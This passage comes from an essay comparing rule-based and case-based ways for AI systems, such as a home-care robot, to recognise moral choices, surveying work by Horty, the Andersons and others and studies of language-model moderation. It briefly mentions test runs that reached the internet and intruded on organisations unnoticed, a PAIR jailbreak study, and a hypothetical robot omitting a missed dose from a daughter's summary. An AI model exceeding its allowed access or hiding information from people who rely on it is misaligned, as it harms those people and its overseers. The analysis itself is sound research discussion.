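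People can supply such information by complaining, but only if they know that something happened. The daughter never saw the line, so she can't complain about it. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's reviewers also had an advantage over the robot's auditor, because they knew to look for runs that had reached the internet.

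A complaint or audit can repair the case base only if it identifies the particular decision, supplies any facts the robot lacked, and provides a label from someone who didn't simply accept the robot's. A general complaint that the summaries are unreliable would justify an investigation but wouldn't be enough to correct a case.

Correcting one case may not be enough. If a carer relabels the missed blood-pressure tablet as a moral choice, the missed blood thinner is still labelled as an ordinary choice in the case base, and the next identical request will match it perfectly. In *Case Provenance*, Leake and Whitehead propose recording how a system derived each case, especially where feedback arrives late. Their experiments on two data sets illustrate how this record can help correct related cases. The robot had copied the blood thinner's label from the tablet, and then the label for the two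 missed doses from the blood thinner, so it could use the record to find both.

The robot would have to store this history for every label, and an auditor would have to read what the man said in his own home, including things he asked the robot to keep private. If he refused, the robot would have to rely on complaints and on whatever its carers happened to notice.

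## Should cases replace rules or work with them?

A carer can correct the robot's label for the missed blood-pressure tablet only if she finds out about the request. Similarly, an engineer can correct a faulty rule only if he finds out that it went wrong. Cases and rules share several weaknesses like this, so the choice between them should depend on how they differ.

### The two methods on recognition alone

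Both methods need a vocabulary of facts. Rules also need trigger conditions, while cases need labels and a similarity measure.

A rule-based robot usually misses a moral choice that its rules don't cover, whereas a case-based robot in a situation unlike its stored cases may either miss a moral choice or mistake an ordinary choice for one. The rule-based robot's failure is partly a result of its design. An engineer could have it flag anything that no rule covers, but she would then need rules for ordinary choices too, such as whether to open the blinds.

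When the engineer widens a rule, the robot's answer changes only in situations that meet the new condition, and she can usually say which situations those are. A carer can store a case in a minute, but the new case may also change the robot's answer in other situations, as happened with the birthday present.

A computer can verify a fixed case base the same way it verifies rules, by testing every combination of yes-or-no features. But the result holds only until the robot stores another case, and cases stored as free text cannot be tested exhaustively.

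Rule-based and case-based explanations differ most when the robot doesn't flag a situation as a moral choice. If no rule fired, a rule-based robot has no record to explain why, whereas a case-based robot can show that it treated the missed dose like a routine reminder. An auditor might then spot the mistake at once.

| | Rules | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| What people specify beforehand | Vocabulary and trigger conditions | Vocabulary, labelled examples of both kinds, similarity measure |
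| Typical error outside coverage | Miss | Miss or false alarm, depending on the nearest case |
| Repair | An engineer edits a condition | A carer relabels or adds a case, which also affects its neighbours |
| Verification | Lasts until someone edits the rules | Lasts until the robot stores a case |
| Explanation of an alert | The condition that held | A similar episode |
| Explanation of a miss | None | The ordinary case that the robot matched |

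A designer could run a rule-based and a case-based recogniser together and flag whatever either one flags. Whether that helps depends on how many false alarms the case-based recogniser adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that written rules catch 12 of the 20 moral choices in 10,000 decisions and raise 100 false alarms. If a miss counts as 50 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the rules alone lead to 100 + 8 × 50 = 500 units of harm. A case-based recogniser that caught 70% of the remaining eight moral choices would prevent 280 units on average. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would add about 494 false alarms and so do more harm than good. Its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 2.8% for it to be worth adding. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two recognisers with the same vocabulary will tend to miss the same things.

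Another arrangement uses cases to interpret rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a judge who starts with the rules in statutes or constitutions, looks to precedents for the patterns behind them, and extends those patterns to the case before her. Similarly, the robot could have a rule to flag any request to mislead someone. The rule would be short enough for a nurse to read and object to, and because "mislead" is vague, a set of cases would show what counts as misleading.

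### Cases as ranked rules

The philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone can formulate a fully qualified moral rule, has a model of legal precedent that makes the line between cases and rules hard to draw. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes this "reason model", in which a precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason. The reason is a set of factors favouring the winning side that the judge considered sufficient for the outcome, given all the factors favouring the losing side.

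Horty's subject is courts, but the two outcomes can just as well be "moral" and "ordinary". Suppose a carer has decided two cases for the home-care robot:

| Case | Factors for "moral" | Factors for "ordinary" | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fall | reliance on a report, health risk | private matter, frequent request | moral | reliance |
| Birthday present | secrecy | private matter, frequent request | ordinary | private matter |

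Each decision ranks the winning reason above the reasons against it. The decision about the hidden fall ranks reliance above a private matter, a frequent request, and the two combined. The decision about the birthday present ranks a private matter above secrecy. Later decisions may add to this ranking but must not contradict it.

In the missed dose case, reliance, health risk and secrecy favour flagging a moral choice, while the private nature of the matter and the frequency of such requests favour treating it as ordinary. If the robot called it ordinary because it is a private matter, it would rank privacy above reliance, but the hidden fall case already ranks reliance above privacy. Citing the frequency of such requests, or both factors together, would conflict with that case too, so the robot has to flag a moral choice.

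Now suppose the man asks the robot not to mention that he smoked a cigarette in the garden, and nobody relies on it to report his smoking. Health risk and secrecy favour calling the choice moral, while the privacy of the matter favours calling it ordinary. Calling it ordinary would rank privacy above health risk, and calling it moral would do the reverse. Neither ranking contradicts the earlier cases, so they leave the question open. This is useful because the robot can treat an open question as a signal to ask someone. A nearest-case search would have returned a label anyway, unless the designers had picked a suitable minimum similarity.

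The model also allows exceptions. If the daughter was in the room and saw her father forget the pill, the robot has a new factor to consider, "she already knows". The robot may rank this factor above reliance, since the factor was absent when the carer decided about the fall.

An engineer could have written much the same thing by hand:

1. If someone relies on the report, flag the request.
2. If the matter is private, let it pass.
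3. If the request involves secrecy, flag it.

If the first rule takes priority over the second, and the second over the third, these rules give the same answer as the two cases wherever the cases settle the matter. So cases can work as prioritised rules, and the practical difference is largely in how people supply and revise the knowledge. The engineer has to work out the whole order in advance, while the carer judges one episode at a time and the order develops from her decisions.

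She does have to give a reason, and experienced people often can't. Horty's second version, the "result model", treats all the factors on the winning side as the reason. Under that version, the hidden fall shows only that reliance and health risk together outweigh the rest. A request to leave a visitor out of the summary, which involves reliance but no health risk, would remain undecided. A carer who can't explain her decisions can still teach the robot, but she will need more cases.

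The model does not answer the circularity objection, because the factors have to be in the description before anyone can rank them. It also fixes which side each factor favours. Other factors may outweigh secrecy, but secrecy can never count towards "ordinary". A particularist like Dancy would reject this restriction.

### Learning a principle from judged cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, use a program to turn cases into a rule. They presented GenEth, the most general of their systems, in 2014. An ethicist describes a dilemma between two actions and scores how far each satisfies or violates each relevant duty, for example from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's. The ethicist then states which action is right, and the program keeps the opposite preference as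 a counterexample.

Take the choice between telling the daughter about a missed pill and keeping quiet. With invented scores, the differences (telling minus keeping quiet) might be:

| Missed pill | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Ethicist's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner | +2 | +2 | −2 | tell |
| Vitamin | 0 | +1 | −2 | keep quiet |

The program looks for conditions that cover every judgement and none of the reversals. It uses inductive logic programming, a technique that finds logical rules to fit examples. Here it could learn that one action is preferable to another if

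- it does better at preventing harm (a difference of at least 1), or
- it does no worse at preventing harm and better at respecting autonomy.

This principle also applies to cases no ethicist has judged. If a missed blood-pressure tablet has a difference of +1 on harm, the robot should tell the daughter. But the principle may be too broad. Suppose the man has a mild rash that he finds humiliating, with a difference of +1 on harm and −4 on autonomy, and the ethicist says to keep quiet. The first condition then gives the wrong answer, so the program has to narrow it. The judged cases remain available, so anyone who questions the principle can look up the decisions behind it.

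The Andersons applied the method to elder care with a Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds a patient to take his medicine. If he refuses, the robot must decide when to notify an overseer, such as his doctor. The overseer enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur, along with similar figures for the lost benefit. The scores change as the hours pass, and the robot notifies the overseer once the principle favours doing so.

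To test GenEth's principles, the Andersons put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. That is good evidence about judgement in the four narrow domains they tested. The test didn't measure whether the program can recognise a moral choice, because every question already presented a dilemma and listed the options.

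The medicine robot would do well on the evening of the missed dose, because its designers had foreseen that refusing or skipping medicine raises a moral question. A later eldercare robot by the same designers has no gate. It uses a learned principle to rank every available action, including charging its battery. But it works out its duties from a fixed list of things it can perceive, such as a low battery or a refused medicine, so it will register a request to keep quiet only if somebody has put that on the list.

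John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim objected in 2018 that such a system rests on intuitions, which can conflict. If two ethicists disagree about the rash, the program cannot determine which is right. Hooker and Kim would instead derive principles from the requirement that an agent's reasons be coherent. Roughly, one such principle is that the agent could still achieve its purpose if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. If every care robot left out missed doses on request, families would stop trusting the summaries, and the omission would no longer reassure anyone.

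The Andersons' method offers some protection against mistaken judgements. If the ethicist judges two cases with identical scores differently, no principle can cover both, which reveals the contradiction. She must then change a judgement, add a duty or use a finer scale. The Andersons also want machines to act only where ethicists agree. Neither safeguard helps if the ethicists agree because they share a mistake.

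The objection is weaker for recognition, since people who disagree about the rash may well agree that it calls for thought. Hooker and Kim's alternative is also difficult to apply to recognition, because it tests reasons that somebody has already described. "I am leaving out a line because the user asked me to edit his summary" passes the test easily, and would fail only if the description mentioned the daughter's trust.

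### Rules learned from a judge's complaints

More recent agents learn rules from being told what they did wrong. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) combines Horty's logic of reasons with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions work. The agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander around, sometimes fall into the water, and drown if nobody pulls them out. The agent can also knock someone off the bridge by walking into them.

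The agent starts without any moral rules. At each step:

1. It receives the state of its world, with labels for the relevant facts, such as "a person is drowning" or "a person is on the bridge".
2. It works out its obligations from the rules whose conditions appear among the labels. If two obligations conflict and neither has priority, it picks one at random.
3. It rules out every action that doesn't fit those obligations and chooses among the rest.
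4. If it has violated an obligation, a "moral judge" tells it what it should have done and why. The agent adds that as a rule and ranks it above the rules it had followed.

Suppose the agent waits for someone to cross the bridge while another person drowns. The judge replies that the agent should have rescued the second person because they were drowning. From then on, the agent gives rescuing priority over waiting.

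The agent learns to recognise moral choices as well as judge them. Before it receives its first complaint, it walks past a drowning person as if nothing were at stake, and so misses a moral choice. The complaint teaches it that someone drowning calls for a moral response, so it learns which labels matter. But the environment supplies the labels. The agent never has to work out from splashing and shouting that someone is drowning, and this kind of inference was the hard part for the home-care robot.

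The judge also reports only violations, and the procedure adds rules without removing any. If the agent learned a needless rule and kept stopping for it, the judge would not object as long as the agent broke no real obligation. That suits a designer who worries far more about missed obligations than about false alarms, but the false alarms would accumulate. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, and their paper contains no evaluation.

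Dargasz (2025) built the first working version for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. It handles the two duties separately. One component blocks moves that would push someone off the bridge, and a trained network carries out rescues. Dargasz reports promising first results, including in a comparison with an agent rewarded for moral outcomes, but also some limitations. Her agent, too, reasons from ready-made propositions, such as "a person is in the water".

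The moral judge in her experiments was another program with written rules. That is a sensible way to test the learning, but the knowledge already existed as rules before the agent learned it from cases. The main practical argument for the method is that people would find it easier to complain about individual mistakes than to write the rules themselves, and the experiments can't show whether this is true.

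### Precedents and policies in language models

With language models, designers can put rules and cases in the same prompt. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed collecting cases to complement the written principles that developers use to guide a model. For legal advice, they gathered 33 starting questions, many from an online forum, and held six workshops in which 20 legal experts named the facts that would change how an AI should respond. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data, one such fact was whether any players were children. GPT-4 then wrote variations of the questions that differed in one of these facts, and members of the public were to rate five styles of response to each, from a refusal to a detailed answer.

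The proposal is about judging how to respond, and it includes no test of whether the finished collection improves a model. But its method of varying one fact at a time would suit a recogniser. A few such changes could turn the request about the missed dose into the one about the birthday present, and carers could mark the step at which it stops being a moral choice.

Two of the same researchers, Chen and Zhang (2023), tested past decisions against written guidelines in *Case Law Grounding*. The tasks were to decide whether to remove a Reddit comment and to judge how toxic a post is, and the goal was to match the decisions of five particular groups. A person or language model using cases looked at 15 similar past decisions and marked which ones applied, and the final decision followed from those. In four of the groups, people using cases were 16 to 23 percentage points more accurate than people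 using guidelines, and language models gained 21 to 33 points. In the fifth, a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, neither difference was statistically significant.

The gain depended on making the precedents binding. In those four groups, when people saw the same past cases but then decided freely, they did no better than with guidelines. Perhaps people are better at telling which past cases resemble the present one than at reaching a verdict. If so, a support centre might get better answers by asking staff which stored cases a request resembles than by asking them whether it is a moral choice. Chen and Zhang's participants were given a question about each comment, so the experiment itself measured judgement.

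In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing recognition by measuring both how models handled harmful requests and whether they helped with harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. They gave three open models either a long safety code or a short one with illustrative cases. The long code made all three models less helpful on harmless requests. On harmful requests, the short code with cases did better than the long code throughout. When attackers used a method called PAIR to disguise harmful requests to the smaller Llama model, its harmfulness score was 64 with the long code, 58 with the short code and cases, and 38 with no safety instructions. Both kinds of guidance therefore made this model more harmful under that attack.

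Training gave better results. The same model scored 34 after training on reasoning that cited detailed codes, and 28 after training on reasoning that used a short code and cases. In these comparisons, the versions with cases also had much shorter rules, so some of the benefit may have come from dropping the long code.

Precedents can also push a model toward the wrong decision. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide 65 borderline refund and claim requests under nine written policies. Each request came with three nearly identical past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game whose online mode had disappeared. The model approved the refund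 in none of six tries when the past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases included no recorded decisions, those that deserved approval lowered the approval rate by 26 points compared with those that deserved denial. One explanation is that a doubtful request looks weaker beside strong ones. The effect was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved, so it wasn't simply a correction of mistaken approvals.

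In Yao and colleagues' tests of judgement, the pull of the recorded decisions shrank to 9 points when the past cases were near-copies of a different request, but the effect of the contrast between the facts remained, at 22 points. Both effects could also occur when a language model uses retrieved cases to recognise moral choices. If a missed tablet were wrongly recorded as ordinary, that case would pull the model towards "ordinary". A case base full of dramatic emergencies might also make a missed dose look trivial.

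They also tried having a model decide each retrieved case afresh and replace its stored label. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, this seemed to remove most of the resulting distortion. But the model introduced errors of its own, and the improvement fell short of their 70% goal on the measure they had planned in advance.

The experiment nearest to recognition uses posts that are mostly ordinary. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, took 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky, of which human reviewers judged only 2.7% unsafe. Models received either the full written policy or examples of past decisions. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that were unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe posts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two:

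| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the best results with each kind of guidance are about equal, and that examples take more computing time. Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower with them. But their measure, F1, doesn't account for how bad each error is. With examples, Gemma 4 missed 8% of the unsafe posts instead of 33%, but raised about 2.2 false alarms for each correct flag instead of 1.4. If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the examples cut the total harm by about two-thirds, even though they lowered F1. The size of that gain is uncertain because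 the sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts.

The examples may only have made the model more likely to flag things, which a designer could achieve more easily by lowering a threshold. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, designed their tests to distinguish this effect from an improvement in judgement. They studied two models that return a choice or a probability instead of text. Retrieved precedents generally helped one of them, Jev, tell harmful posts from harmless ones. With the other, Laya, they often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling them apart.

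Another result from Bluesky matters more for case-based reasoning. Majumdar and colleagues chose their examples at random, by how typical they were of each kind of violation, or by how similar they were to the post under review, as a case-based system would. Typical examples worked best for most models. Similar ones did much worse because the models flagged too many posts, often as rude. This probably happened because each prompt contained ten similar examples of every kind of violation but only ten safe posts in all, which the researchers did not choose for their similarity to the post under review.

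Even this experiment tests something narrower than noticing a moral choice. Each post came separately with a request to classify it, and a post can break a platform's rules without posing a dilemma. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) also suggests that moderation models are better at finding relevant evidence than at using it. The best model scored 69 out of 100 at identifying which individual rules applied and 64.5 at judging whether the evidence was sufficient for a decision. When the right outcome depended on added context, the best score for handling paired contexts correctly was only 35. A home-care robot built on such a model might list the missed dose, the secrecy and the daughter as facts, yet fail to recognise that together they were reason enough to stop and think.
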